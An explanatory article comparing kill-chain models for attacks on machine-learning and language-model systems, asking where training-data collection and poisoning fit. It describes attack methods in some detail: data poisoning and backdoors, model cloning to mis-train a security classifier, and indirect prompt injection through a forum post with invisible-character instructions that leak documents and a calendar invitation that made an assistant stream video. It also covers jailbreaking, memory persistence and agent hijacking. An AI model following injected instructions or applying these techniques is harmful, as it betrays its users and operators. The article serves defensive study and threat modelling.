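# Kill-chain models of attacks on AI systems and the place of training-data collection in them

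## What is a kill chain, and what is there to attack in a machine-learning system?

A kill chain is a model of an attack as a series of ordered steps, and defenders use it to decide where they can stop the attack. The phrase comes from military targeting. In 2011 three employees of Lockheed Martin, the American defence contractor, applied it to intrusions into computer networks. Security researchers have since adapted it to attacks on machine-learning systems, that is, software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote down. ("AI kill chain" can also mean an intrusion in which the attacker uses AI, or the use of AI in military targeting; neither is the sense here.)

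Unlike an ordinary office network, a machine-learning system depends on training examples that someone has to gather, and an attacker can tamper with them before the model exists. If an attack on a model is a chain of steps, where in the chain does gathering the training data come, and why would a defender care?

Training-data collection is the developer's gathering of the data from which a model will learn, by crawling the web, licensing archives, paying people to label examples or logging users' activity. Its place in the kill chain matters because defenders can interrupt only the steps still to come, and can watch only those that happen on their own systems. If an attack begins at collection, guarding collection stops it at the outset. But if the attacker has already spent months choosing a target and preparing material, the developer first sees the data rather late in the attack. Whether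 collection comes early or late depends largely on whether one counts the developer's steps or the attacker's.

### The seven steps of an intrusion

US military doctrine divides an engagement into six steps: find the target, fix its location, track it, choose a weapon, engage, and assess the effect. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) explains that this process is called a "chain" because a failure at any point interrupts all of it. For the military, that is a warning about its own operations, but the paper applies the idea to network intrusions, where it is the attacker who has to complete the chain.

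They had in mind well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal secrets from the same few organisations. Their case study starts with a phishing email that Lockheed Martin's incident team caught on 3 March 2009. It went to five people, appeared to come from a real employee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and carried a committee nomination form as a PDF. The table below shows what this attacker did at each of the seven steps (or would have done, had someone opened the file unprotected) and the defensive measures the paper lists for each.

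| Step | The email of 3 March 2009 | Defensive measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance: researching and choosing targets | The attacker picked five recipients and copied a genuine form from the institute's website | Web analytics, firewall rules |
| 2. Weaponization: packing an exploit and a remote-access program into one file | The attacker hid an installer and the genuine form inside a malicious PDF | Network intrusion detection and prevention |
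| 3. Delivery: getting the file to the victim | The email left a Yahoo webmail account | A vigilant user, proxy filter, antivirus on incoming traffic, queuing |
| 4. Exploitation: triggering the attacker's code | Opening the PDF would have exploited a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that Adobe had announced but not yet patched | Host intrusion detection, patching, data execution prevention |
| 5. Installation: gaining a lasting foothold | The installer would have placed a remote-access program among Internet Explorer's files | Host intrusion detection, confining programs to one part of the disk, antivirus |
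| 6. Command and control: opening a line to the attacker | The program would have contacted the attacker's server through valid web requests | Network intrusion detection and prevention, firewall rules, a tarpit (deliberately slow connections), redirected address lookups |
| 7. Actions on objectives: stealing or damaging data | The attacker never got this far | Audit logs, traffic limits, a honeypot (a decoy system) |

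The original paper arranges the measures in a grid whose columns are six verbs from US doctrine on information operations: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. The row for exploitation shows how the verbs differ. Intrusion-detection software on the victim's machine can detect the exploit without stopping it. A patch denies the exploit by removing the flaw. Data execution prevention, which blocks code from running in memory meant for data, disrupts the exploit after it has started. No row has an entry under all six verbs, and the paper recommends that companies use these gaps to decide what to buy or build next.

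The case for the model is that an attacker must complete every step, so the defender can stop an attack by blocking any one of them. One good barrier is enough to stop a single attempt, but these attackers come back. A second email, about a missile-defence conference, arrived the next day. The team was able to block it because it had the same sender address, exploit and installer as the first. A third came on 23 March under the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup". It had a new sender, new recipients and a PowerPoint file exploiting a flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and patched it in May. The team still stopped the email because the attacker had reused the installer, the control server and one relaying internet address.

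Hutchins and colleagues conclude that such attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders. Three attempts by one adversary, all of which the company caught, are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the paper doesn't say how many attempts the company missed. The argument also depends on attackers reusing their tools, because an attacker who changed every tool each time would leave little to recognise. Hutchins and colleagues reply that changing everything would cost too much, which is plausible for a long campaign but less so for a single, well-prepared strike.

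The case study also shows that a defender sees little of the early chain as it happens. The attacker carried out the weaponization elsewhere, and the team learned about it and the copied form by taking the attachment apart. Hutchins and colleagues draw the general rule that a defender who detects an intrusion at one step can assume the earlier steps have already succeeded, and should work backwards to reconstruct them.

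### ATT&CK, a catalogue without a fixed order

Seven steps describe an attack only coarsely. A defender who knows that an intruder must install something still doesn't know which logs to read. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, is more detailed. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, started it in 2013 for a project on detecting intruders who were already inside a network. According to the catalogue's design paper, *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques grouped under 9 tactics. For company networks and cloud services, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) now lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques.

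A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given point, such as getting passwords. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, such as copying stored credentials from the operating system. A procedure, the most specific level, is exactly how a known group carried out a technique, including the tool it used.

Lockheed Martin's phases come in a fixed order, but MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes ATT&CK's tactics as unordered and adds that a single intrusion may not include them all, because attackers' goals change as they go. Strom and colleagues treat tactics as "tags" on techniques, and one technique can carry several. For example, scheduling a task to run on the victim's computer can help an attacker both stay in place and gain higher permissions. The catalogue can still look like a chain because MITRE prints the tactics in a row from reconnaissance to impact. MITRE calls the two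 models complementary. A short sequence is useful for finding where an attack could have been stopped, while a catalogue is better for checking whether anyone would have noticed a given move.

Strom and colleagues also warn against using ATT&CK as a checklist. They call coverage of every technique unrealistic, partly because many of the listed actions are ones that legitimate administrators also perform routinely. The entries come largely from publicly reported incidents, but most discovered incidents never become public. A behaviour's absence from ATT&CK is therefore weak evidence that attackers don't use it.

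One of the 15 tactics, Collection, could be confused with training-data collection. MITRE defines it as the attacker trying "to gather data of interest to their goal". MITRE at first counted this as part of exfiltration, the removal of stolen data, but later separated the two because an attacker may gather files well before sending them out, and because a defender can catch each action in a different place. ATLAS, MITRE's sister catalogue for attacks on AI systems, also has a Collection tactic. In both catalogues the attacker gathers material from the victim, whereas in training-data collection the developer gathers material, much of it from strangers, who may include an attacker.

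### From gathering data to retraining

A spam filter illustrates the stages of a simple machine-learning system. The developer gathers emails, removes duplicates and broken files, and has someone label each email as spam or legitimate. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The developer tests the model on emails it was not trained on, then deploys it. Spammers change their habits, so the developer later gathers new emails and trains the model again.

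Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through the same stages but need data to be gathered more than once. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrate this with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Its pre-training used a huge quantity of raw, low-quality internet text. Fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a general model into an assistant, used a small, carefully prepared set of ideal answers. The third dataset was people's comparisons between answers, which were used to train a second model to predict what people prefer. The fourth was a set of human prompts, which the assistant was trained to answer in ways the second model predicted people would prefer.

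These four collections are very different. A developer can have staff read a few thousand ideal answers, but nobody can read all the pre-training text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters should be trained on 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). One company may also train the general model, another fine-tune it, and a third build it into a product, so the firm harmed by a poisoned data set may never have seen the data.

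### Which attack touches which stage

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They mostly divide the life cycle into two stages, training and deployment. Their map of a model's life cycle includes data collection, and they name internet sources as a possible target, but data collection is not a separate category in their classification.

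In data poisoning, which targets the training stage, the attacker adds, changes or removes training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The crudest method is to mislabel examples, but some attackers cannot control the labels. For example, a person who uploads a malicious program to a malware-sharing service does not decide how antivirus tools will classify it. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks under this restriction "clean-label" and consider them more realistic, though they generally require more poisoned examples. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably reveal an attack meant to make a spam filter so unreliable that its owner switches it off, but an attack meant to let through a single chosen email would barely affect the test results. A related attack, model poisoning, alters the model's parameters directly instead of the data, for instance in a model that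 the attacker offers for download.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. (In network security, the word means a hidden remote-access program, like the one in the 2009 email.) In the first published example, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. A backdoor planted this way involves two stages, since the attacker must reach the training data and later present the trigger to the deployed model. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks on predictive systems that require control of both the training data and the deployed model's input. A defender can therefore stop the attack at either stage, and the two stages are often years apart and in different organisations.

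Evasion happens entirely at deployment. The attacker alters the input and leaves the model unchanged. For example, researchers made a vision system misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Real attackers seem to need less ingenuity than the research literature suggests. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had disguised by methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

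In model extraction, the attacker sends queries to a deployed model and works out its design or parameters from the replies. The attacker can't make an exact copy but may be able to build a model that performs about as well. Extraction is often a step toward another goal. In one demonstration, researchers who wanted to get past an email-protection product from the security company Proofpoint trained an imitation of its model, studied the imitation, and used what they learned against the real one. They carried out this chain of attack without touching the model's training data.

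Prompt injection is also a deployment-stage attack, in which the attacker places instructions in text the model reads to make it act against its user or operator. It works because a language model receives instructions and other text through the same channel, with no reliable marker to distinguish them. Sometimes the attacker is the user, who types the instructions into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants them in an email, a web page, or a retrieval store, which is a collection of documents that the model searches while answering but is not trained on.

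Indirect prompt injection and data poisoning can look identical to an observer, because both can involve putting text on a web page and waiting. If a deployed model retrieves the page, the text takes effect immediately, and deleting the page removes it. If a crawler adds the page to a training set instead, any effect appears in the next model, and deleting the page afterwards does not change that model's parameters.

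Retraining blurs the line between the two stages further. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in practice, since it requires some control over training, and they list only a few documented cases. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter. Others submitted variants of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, so that its classifier would misclassify that family. All of these attacks began after the model's release and relied on its continuing to learn from what the public sent in, which gave the attackers some control over training without a break-in.

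## How have kill chains been rewritten for attacks on AI systems?

Lockheed Martin's seven steps assume that the attacker wants to run a program on somebody's computer. An attack on an AI system may need only a sentence in an email or a run of odd-looking network traffic. Since 2017 several groups have rewritten the steps to cover such attacks. Their chains differ in length and order, largely because each group considered a different kind of AI system.

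### Mis-training a security filter

A company that screens its network traffic with a machine-learning classifier has to keep retraining it, because intruders keep changing their methods. Anyone who can send the company traffic can therefore influence what the classifier learns, much as spammers tried to do with Gmail's filter. Nguyen (2017), in *Attacking Machine Learning Models as Part of a Cyber Kill Chain*, built an early kill chain around this weakness and claimed it as the first for machine-learning models. It keeps Lockheed Martin's steps, names and order included, but changes what happens in them:

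1. Reconnaissance: the attacker finds out what kind of model the defenders use and whether it resembles an open-source project. An insider can help by leaking harmless-sounding facts, such as how many analysts work a shift.
2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares probes, which are inputs close to the line the model draws between normal and malicious traffic, and software that adjusts them as the line moves.
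3. Delivery: the attacker sends a first wave of borderline traffic. After a while the analysts may loosen the model's settings.
4. Exploitation: the attacker sends enough probes to build a clone of the model, then studies the clone in private.
5. Installation: the attacker uses more probes to mis-train the real model, so that it will let later attacks through.
6. Command and control: the attacker sets up a hidden channel to compromised machines inside the network.
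7. Action: the attacker pursues the real goal.

The last two steps are almost the same as in the 2011 chain, because the model is only a defense that the attacker has to get past. The biggest change is at installation, the fifth step, where the attacker gains a foothold by altering what the model has learned instead of installing new software on the victim's machines. This works only if the model keeps learning from traffic that outsiders can send, so an attacker cannot carry out this step against a model that the developer trained once and then froze.

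Cloning a model can also take many queries. Nguyen cites experiments from 2016 in which researchers needed 41 queries on average to copy a very simple classifier, but 54,100 to copy a small neural network exactly. A protected company would probably notice that many. Nguyen responds that an attacker may need only a 90% accurate copy, and that an exact copy would soon be out of date because analysts retune the model so often. This is plausible, but Nguyen doesn't measure how many queries the rougher copy would take.

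Nguyen demonstrated the attack on a public version of IBM's Watson image classifier, with domestic cats standing in for normal traffic and female lions for attacks. The main version of the classifier was trained on 50 pictures of each. An imaginary attacker called Bob sends it six new cats and six new lions, records the labels and confidence scores, and uses them to build his own copy of the classifier. He then tests his copy on animals that fall in between, such as bobcats and cheetahs. He sends the most promising picture to the real classifier, and if the score isn't what his copy predicted, he corrects the copy and tries another. Finally, he looks for pictures that the real classifier places on the border between the two classes. If he sends enough of these, the analysts may adjust the classifier to accept them, and he can repeat the process until it would let a real attack through.

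Nguyen gives no success rate for this attack and says only that the mis-training may happen. The demonstration included no network traffic or analysts, so it illustrates the steps but does not show that they would work against a real company.

Hutchins and colleagues listed defences for each step, but Nguyen makes only general recommendations. The most useful is to make models auditable. Developers would log who changed a model, how far it has drifted and how its error rates have changed, so that they could go back to an earlier version. The log would also give them a chance of spotting the fifth step, which otherwise looks like routine tuning.

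### A forum post that leaks documents

In 2025 the chipmaker NVIDIA published a kill chain for applications in which a language model answers questions, searches documents and sometimes acts on the user's behalf. *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* divides an attack into recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. Recon still comes first, while weaponization and delivery roughly merge into "poison", in which the attacker puts malicious input where the model will read it. "Hijack" replaces exploitation, "persist" replaces installation, and "impact" replaces actions on objectives.

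NVIDIA uses "poison" to cover much more than data poisoning. It lists direct and indirect prompt injection first, then includes tampering with training data among other methods. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) objects to using the word on its own, because an attacker could poison pre-training data, a retrieval store, an assistant's memory or the description of a tool.

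NVIDIA's worked example is a hypothetical attack on an application with a retrieval store. The store holds valuable internal documents behind access controls, but it also takes in comments from a developer forum where the attacker can post.

During recon, the attacker reads the application's documentation, provokes error messages and tries different inputs. The attacker learns that forum comments end up in the store, that the web page displaying the answers has a weakness that might leak data, and that the application doesn't strip out certain characters that people can't see but the language model can read. NVIDIA gives no defence for this step of the example, but its general advice on recon is to limit access to authorised users, remove revealing details from error messages and other outputs, watch for probing, and train the model not to give away sensitive information.

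The attacker then writes a forum post with instructions hidden in invisible characters, and a program that collects new posts copies the post into the store. At this stage the operator can clean public sources before they enter the store, run a detector for injected instructions, and filter out the invisible characters.

The application retrieves the post only when another user asks about its subject. It then gives the language model the post along with related internal documents. The model follows the hidden instructions and encodes the documents' contents in its answer, in a form that will make a browser send them elsewhere. NVIDIA's main defence against the hijack is to process forum material and internal documents in separate calls to the model, so that the call containing the hidden instructions contains no secrets. Rephrasing or summarising each source first might also break the instructions.

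Persistence takes no further effort from the attacker, because the post can work again whenever someone's question retrieves it. Keeping the sources apart limits the damage, and logging the sources behind each answer lets the operator find and delete the post.

The impact comes when the user's browser loads the answer and automatically sends a request containing the documents' contents to the attacker's server. The operator can still prevent the theft by removing web addresses from the model's answers. A content security policy, which restricts the sites a browser may contact, can also block the request.

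These defences are not equally strong. An attacker can keep rewording the hidden instructions until a detector misses them. Separate processing and the browser rule still help when an attack goes undetected, though separate processing makes it harder for the application to give answers that draw on both kinds of source. NVIDIA gives no measurements of how well any of these defences work. It also has products to promote, as it recommends guardrails (software that checks what goes into and comes out of a model) at every stage after recon and names its own NeMo Guardrails as one way to provide them.

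The example doesn't quite follow NVIDIA's order, either. The post is in the store before it hijacks anything, so the attacker gains persistence during the poison stage.

The application in the example follows a fixed sequence of operations. For agents, which are AI systems that plan their own steps and use tools, NVIDIA added a loop called "iterate/pivot". An attacker who has hijacked an agent can poison more data sources through it, replace its goals, or make it fetch new instructions on every round of work. (Fetching instructions is command and control, which was a separate step in the 2011 chain.) NVIDIA advises operators to restrict the agent's tools, keep checking its plans against the user's original request, and require a person's approval before giving it more access.

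### Reconnaissance after the break-in

NVIDIA's attacker studies the application from outside. In the promptware kill chain, the attacker can leave some of that work to the victim's own AI system. "Promptware" means input that exploits a language model in order to misuse the permissions of the application around it. Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, treat it as a new class of malware, usually written in ordinary English. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay of the same name for the website Lawfare, describe seven stages:

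1. Initial access: the attacker gets malicious instructions into the model's context, the text it has in front of it when it answers, through direct or indirect prompt injection.
2. Privilege escalation: the attacker gets the model to do things that its developer trained it to refuse. The usual word for this is jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the attacker uses the model to find out what data, services and abilities it has.
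4. Persistence: the attacker plants the instructions in the assistant's memory or in documents it will read again.
5. Command and control: the attacker makes the model fetch new orders from the internet.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other users, applications or devices.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, moves money or causes some other harm.

In an ordinary intrusion, reconnaissance typically comes before initial access. For attacks on AI assistants, Schneier and colleagues put it third, after initial access and jailbreaking, because it depends on the model's ability to reason about its own situation. A stranger can't easily tell whether somebody's assistant can read their email, open their windows or send payments, because that depends on what the person has connected to it. But the assistant usually has a list of its own tools. Once the attacker's instructions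 are in its context and a jailbreak has overcome its refusals, it can work out which tools would be useful and continue the attack without the attacker's involvement.

The attacker may still need to do some research beforehand. In one of the two attacks that the essay describes in detail, researchers put instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation, which required knowing that Google's assistant would read it. Developers sometimes limit what an assistant may do immediately after reading untrusted text, so the researchers wrote instructions that would take effect later. The invitation stayed in the user's calendar, which gave the attack persistence. After the user asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened Zoom and secretly streamed video of the user.

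Schneier and colleagues acknowledge that this attack involved neither reconnaissance nor command and control. The other example, an email worm that made AI assistants copy it into outgoing messages, also involved neither. The examples therefore don't illustrate the chain's most original feature, the position of reconnaissance.

The paper's first version had five stages, did not include reconnaissance, and treated command and control as the most advanced form of persistence. The second version added reconnaissance, made command and control a separate stage, and replaced a table of seven attacks with a survey of 36. The longer chain also led to a different conclusion. Nassi and colleagues wrote in the first version that recent attacks already followed the complete chain, but in the second they found that none covered more than five of the seven stages. The attacks hadn't become less capable,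 but whether they complete the chain depends partly on how finely it is divided.

Some of the stages are optional. An attacker doesn't need a jailbreak to get the model to do something it would do anyway, and Schneier and colleagues say that command and control isn't strictly necessary. The first version of the paper adds that attackers may skip stages, merge them or run them at the same time. This weakens Hutchins and colleagues' case for the original kill chain, because blocking a stage doesn't stop an attacker who can skip it.

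The paper is more useful on persistence, where it distinguishes two forms that need different defences. A malicious email in an archive takes effect only when a search retrieves it, and newer messages gradually push it down the results. The operator can defend against it by filtering what the search returns. A malicious instruction in an assistant's long-term memory enters every later conversation, whatever the user asks about. Asking for the user's approval before the assistant writes to memory helps, although people sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

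The second version also matches defences to stages, as Hutchins and colleagues did in 2011. Researchers have concentrated on defences against initial access and privilege escalation. Nassi and colleagues count seven defences against the final actions, three against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance, although the Lawfare essay advises defenders to constrain it. Nassi and colleagues also conclude that every defence strong enough to prevent a stage outright makes the application considerably less useful.

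Their overall advice is to assume that initial access will succeed and to concentrate on the stages after it. NVIDIA's guiding principle, "Assume prompt injection", is much the same. The two differ more on guardrails. Nassi and colleagues regard most of them as pattern-matching that a skilled attacker can get around. They are more positive about systems that enforce fixed rules on what an application may do, and give NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails as an example. With strict enough rules, they say, such systems can prevent harmful actions outright, at some cost in usefulness. That carries more weight than NVIDIA's own recommendation, since the promptware authors work mainly at universities and aren't promoting a product. (Schneier also works for a company called Inrupt.)

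### How far the form has spread

Other kill chains take their stages from MITRE's catalogues instead of Lockheed Martin's model. HiddenLayer's *The Machine Learning Adversary Lifecycle*, which follows ATLAS, has eight: reconnaissance, initial compromise, persistence, discovery, collection, staging, exfiltration and impact. As in ATLAS, the attacker does the collecting, not the developer. HiddenLayer says the attacker's knowledge grows from almost none at reconnaissance to complete knowledge of the model, which makes its weaknesses much easier to find. Most attacks involve several stages, but not necessarily all of them. HiddenLayer, which sells security software for machine-learning models, recommends disrupting attacks early because that is usually cheaper. Its article also sets out a separate lifecycle for developers, from planning and data collection to maintenance, with the security concerns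 at each phase.

*Entangled Threats* (Debus, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a kill chain for quantum machine learning, in which part of a model's calculation runs on a quantum computer, often one that several customers share through the cloud. Its five stages are reconnaissance, initial access, model access or manipulation, persistence, and exfiltration or impact. The paper leaves out weaponization and command and control because attackers in this field don't generally deliver malicious programs or install remote-access tools. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security funded the work.

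Debus and colleagues chose a kill chain because it can, at least in principle, show how an attacker might combine several weaknesses. Sorting attacks by the component under attack, the attacker's role, or the stage of the developer's workflow does not show this. Sorting by workflow stage does show developers where to put a check, they argue, but it may lead them to set priorities that don't match what an attacker will do. But they found that many techniques belonged to more than one stage of the chain, so they organised their literature review by technique. They also list multi-stage attacks as a gap in the research, so their sequence is mostly a reconstruction from attacks that researchers had studied one at a time.

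Researchers have also adapted kill chains for AI agents. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) takes five tactics from ATT&CK and adds one called context manipulation, on the grounds that an attacker who controls what a model treats as true can make it use its tools without running any code. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a six-stage lifecycle that starts when an attacker inserts malicious content and ends with a stage in which the defender detects, contains and recovers from the attack.

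*ChainWatch* (2026) is a design for software that uses the order of the stages to track an attack. It watches an agent's tool calls and estimates which of six stages the attack has reached, since a series of calls can reveal an attack even when a single call may look harmless. So far, its designers have only traced it through five scenarios from the research literature and have not tested it on live traffic.

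### Where the chains disagree

| Chain | System it assumes | Steps | Reconnaissance | Loop | Attacks on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | A security classifier that analysts keep retuning | 7 | First | Not in the chain, though Bob repeats his probing and mis-training | Included, through retraining |
| NVIDIA | A language-model application, possibly an agent | 5 | First | Yes, for agents | One technique in a list |
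| Nassi and colleagues, second version | A language-model application in use | 7 | Third | Not in the chain, though a worm starts again with each new victim | Left out |
| HiddenLayer | Machine-learning systems in general | 8 | First, with "discovery" later | No | Included |
| Debus and colleagues | Quantum machine learning, often on shared computers | 5 | First | No | Included |

The number of steps is the least important difference between these kill chains. A sensible test for a separate stage is whether a defender can catch it in a different place from the other stages, as MITRE asked of its Collection tactic. Command and control passes this test in the promptware chain because an operator can stop an assistant from contacting an unfamiliar server without first finding the instruction in its memory that caused the contact. The case for a separate reconnaissance stage is weaker while nobody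 has a defence against it.

The disagreement about when reconnaissance happens is partly about who does it. NVIDIA's attacker learns about the application by probing it, whereas the promptware attacker gets the model to examine its own surroundings. One attack could easily include both. HiddenLayer allows for this by listing reconnaissance and discovery as separate stages, with discovery able to start once the attacker has access to the model. A defender who looked only for probing from outside would miss an assistant listing its own tools on an attacker's instructions.

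A loop matters more for defence. The attacker behind the three emails of 2009 had to start again each time, but an attacker who has hijacked an agent still controls it after the operator blocks one attempt to spread. The agent can try another route on its next round, so the operator also has to remove whatever is controlling it.

The chains differ most in how they treat training. Nassi and colleagues define promptware as input to a language-model application, so an attacker who tampers with training data falls outside their chain. (The Lawfare essay refers to instructions in material "incorporated into the AI's learning", but the attacks it describes all involve text that a model reads while in use.) NVIDIA's chain mentions training data, but the kinds of persistence it lists are in conversations, memories, shared databases and agents' plans, which leaves no obvious place for a backdoor in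 the model's own parameters. A security team that relied on either chain alone could check everything its model reads and still overlook the data it was trained on. The other three chains include attacks on training but put them at different steps. Nguyen has mis-training at the fifth step of seven, HiddenLayer deals with poisoned data sets mainly at the sixth of eight, and Debus and colleagues usually place poisoning at the second of five.

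## Where does training-data collection sit in the chain?

Kill-chain models differ on whether an attacker poisons training data at the second, fifth or sixth step. Much of this disagreement comes from wording. Security researchers use "data collection" for three different activities and "poisoning" for several different points in the same attack.

### Three meanings of "data collection"

The developer collects training data whether or not anyone wants to attack the model, so collection isn't in itself an attacker's step. It becomes part of an attack only when someone has arranged for the developer to collect something harmful.

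Attackers also gather data to prepare an attack. One technique in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), release 2026.07 of the catalogue, is to download public datasets, ideally ones that the victim uses or that resemble the victim's own. The attacker can then train a proxy for the victim's model and test attacks on it in private. An attacker who can't find a suitable dataset can make one by querying the victim's model and recording the answers, as Bob did in Nguyen's example with cats and lions. The victim may notice a flood of queries, and a victim who hosts the dataset may learn something about who downloaded it, but neither can observe the attacker's work on an offline proxy.

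The Collection tactic usually comes after a break-in, when the attacker looks through the victim's systems for material worth taking. According to MITRE, this material includes models, datasets and records of how people have used a model, and is commonly found in code repositories, model repositories and cloud storage. MITRE also lists ordinary company systems such as SharePoint and Confluence. The attacker may steal the material or use it to plan another operation.

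All three activities can involve the same data. Suppose a hospital gathers scans to train a diagnostic model and publishes some of them. An attacker downloads the published scans to build a proxy model, then breaks into the hospital's systems and copies the rest. Only the hospital's gathering is training-data collection. The download is preparation, and the copying belongs to the Collection tactic.

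The meanings overlap in distillation, where one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. The developer gathering the answers is collecting training data, but the company that owns the original model may see it as theft. MITRE treats it as a form of exfiltration and describes large campaigns in which attackers buy access through resellers, who spread the queries over many accounts and cloud services to make them harder for the owner to spot.

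### ATLAS and its 16 tactics

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) dates to 23 October 2020, according to MITRE's records. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE created it because traditional security models, though still essential, don't fully cover the ways of attacking a system that AI introduces.

MITRE gives each of the 16 tactics a numbered position:

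1. Reconnaissance: gathering information about the AI system to plan an attack.
2. Resource Development: making, buying or stealing what the attack will need, such as accounts, servers or datasets.
3. Initial Access: getting a first foothold in the system.
4. AI Model Access: finding some way to query the model, study it or feed it data.
5. Execution: running malicious code.
6. Persistence: keeping the foothold.
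7. Privilege Escalation: gaining higher permissions.
8. Defense Evasion: avoiding detection by security software that uses AI.
9. Credential Access: stealing account names and passwords.
10. Discovery: exploring the system from the inside.
11. Lateral Movement: reaching other systems, such as the one that trains the models.
12. Collection: gathering models, datasets and other material from the victim.
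13. AI Attack Staging: tailoring the attack to the particular model.
14. Command and Control: communicating with systems the attacker has taken over.
15. Exfiltration: removing the stolen material.
16. Impact: manipulating, interrupting or destroying the victim's AI systems and data, or undermining confidence in them.

Fourteen of these have counterparts in ATT&CK; the exceptions are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. The catalogue is changing fast. It had 15 tactics and 66 techniques in September 2025. MITRE added the Lateral Movement tactic the following month, and the May 2026 release had 101 techniques.

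A low number in ATLAS is weak evidence that a technique comes early in an attack, because attackers needn't follow the numbered order. For example, an intruder might break into a company, move across its network to the training system and poison the data there. ATLAS puts moving across the network 11th and poisoning the data sixth, the reverse of this intruder's order. It puts AI Attack Staging 13th, though an attacker can do some of it offline before any contact with the victim.

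As in ATT&CK, one technique can serve several tactics. For example, "Evade AI Model" is listed under three. It counts as Initial Access when an attacker uses a deepfake to get past a face-recognition login, and as Defense Evasion when malware gets past an AI-based scanner. MITRE also lists it under Impact, presumably for cases where fooling the model is itself the attacker's goal.

One action can also appear as two techniques. MITRE lists copying a model through repeated queries under AI Attack Staging if the attacker wants a proxy to practise on, and under Exfiltration if the attacker wants the model for its own sake. The two descriptions use almost the same words. An operator watching the queries would have trouble telling which purpose the attacker had.

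Since September 2025 MITRE has also labelled each technique by the evidence that it works. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. The labels can change quickly. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* rated model extraction as feasible in release 5.1.0, from late 2025, and as realized in release 2026.07.

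### Where MITRE puts poisoned data

ATLAS has no tactic for training-data collection, but several of its techniques relate to it. In release 2026.07, three of them describe how poisoned data gets from the attacker to the model.

Publishing a poisoned dataset falls under Resource Development, the second stage of the chain. At this point the attacker hasn't reached any victim.

Compromising the data supply chain falls under Initial Access, which is third in the chain. MITRE points out that many AI projects rely on large public datasets, so an attacker can reach a developer by tampering with one. Private datasets are also vulnerable, because companies often hire outside firms to label them, and an attacker can alter the labels at those firms.

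MITRE lists Training Data Poisoning only under Persistence, the sixth tactic in its sequence. The technique includes adding, removing or changing examples, altering labels, and interfering with how the developer collects data or feedback. MITRE probably puts it under Persistence because the model may go on behaving as the attacker wants after the poisoned data is gone. It fits a little loosely there, because MITRE's definition of Persistence is mostly about keeping access to a system through restarts and password changes. A backdoor in a model preserves the attacker's ability to get a chosen answer from the model, but doesn't necessarily give the attacker access to any system.

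Two further techniques concern the model itself. "Poison AI Model" includes training a model on poisoned data, and falls under both Persistence and AI Attack Staging. This may be why HiddenLayer, whose stages follow ATLAS, covers poisoned data sets mainly in its staging step. "Insert Backdoor Trigger", in which the attacker puts the trigger into the deployed model's input, falls only under AI Attack Staging.

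Data collection also appears under AI Model Access, which is fourth in the chain. If a model learns from cameras or other sensors, anyone who can get to the place where they are recording can change the data the developer collects. An attacker could do this without a computer, for example by putting up stickers.

MITRE hasn't always placed poisoning only in the sixth position. An earlier release listed the technique, then called Poison Training Data, under both Resource Development and Persistence. An undated copy of the entry on PromptRiskDB, *Poison Training Data*, also shows both tactics. The copy includes a "realized" label, which MITRE only introduced in September 2025, so the double listing probably lasted at least until then. The technique still had its old name in the May 2026 release, and MITRE last revised the entry on 31 July 2026.

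MITRE most likely made the change to separate preparing the data from its effect on the model. The old definition, which survives in MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, covered modifying datasets or their labels, and an attacker could do that long before contacting a victim. A separate technique already covered putting the result online, but MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* defined it as poisoning training data and then publishing it, so the two entries overlapped. In the 2026.07 release, publishing a dataset belongs to a broader technique called Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, which stays under Resource Development.

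The attack didn't change when MITRE moved the entry. Anyone who cited Poison Training Data in 2025 to show that poisoning is an early step would now have to cite the entry on publishing instead. MITRE could well move entries again, so their positions are better evidence of how it has organised the catalogue than of when attacks happen.

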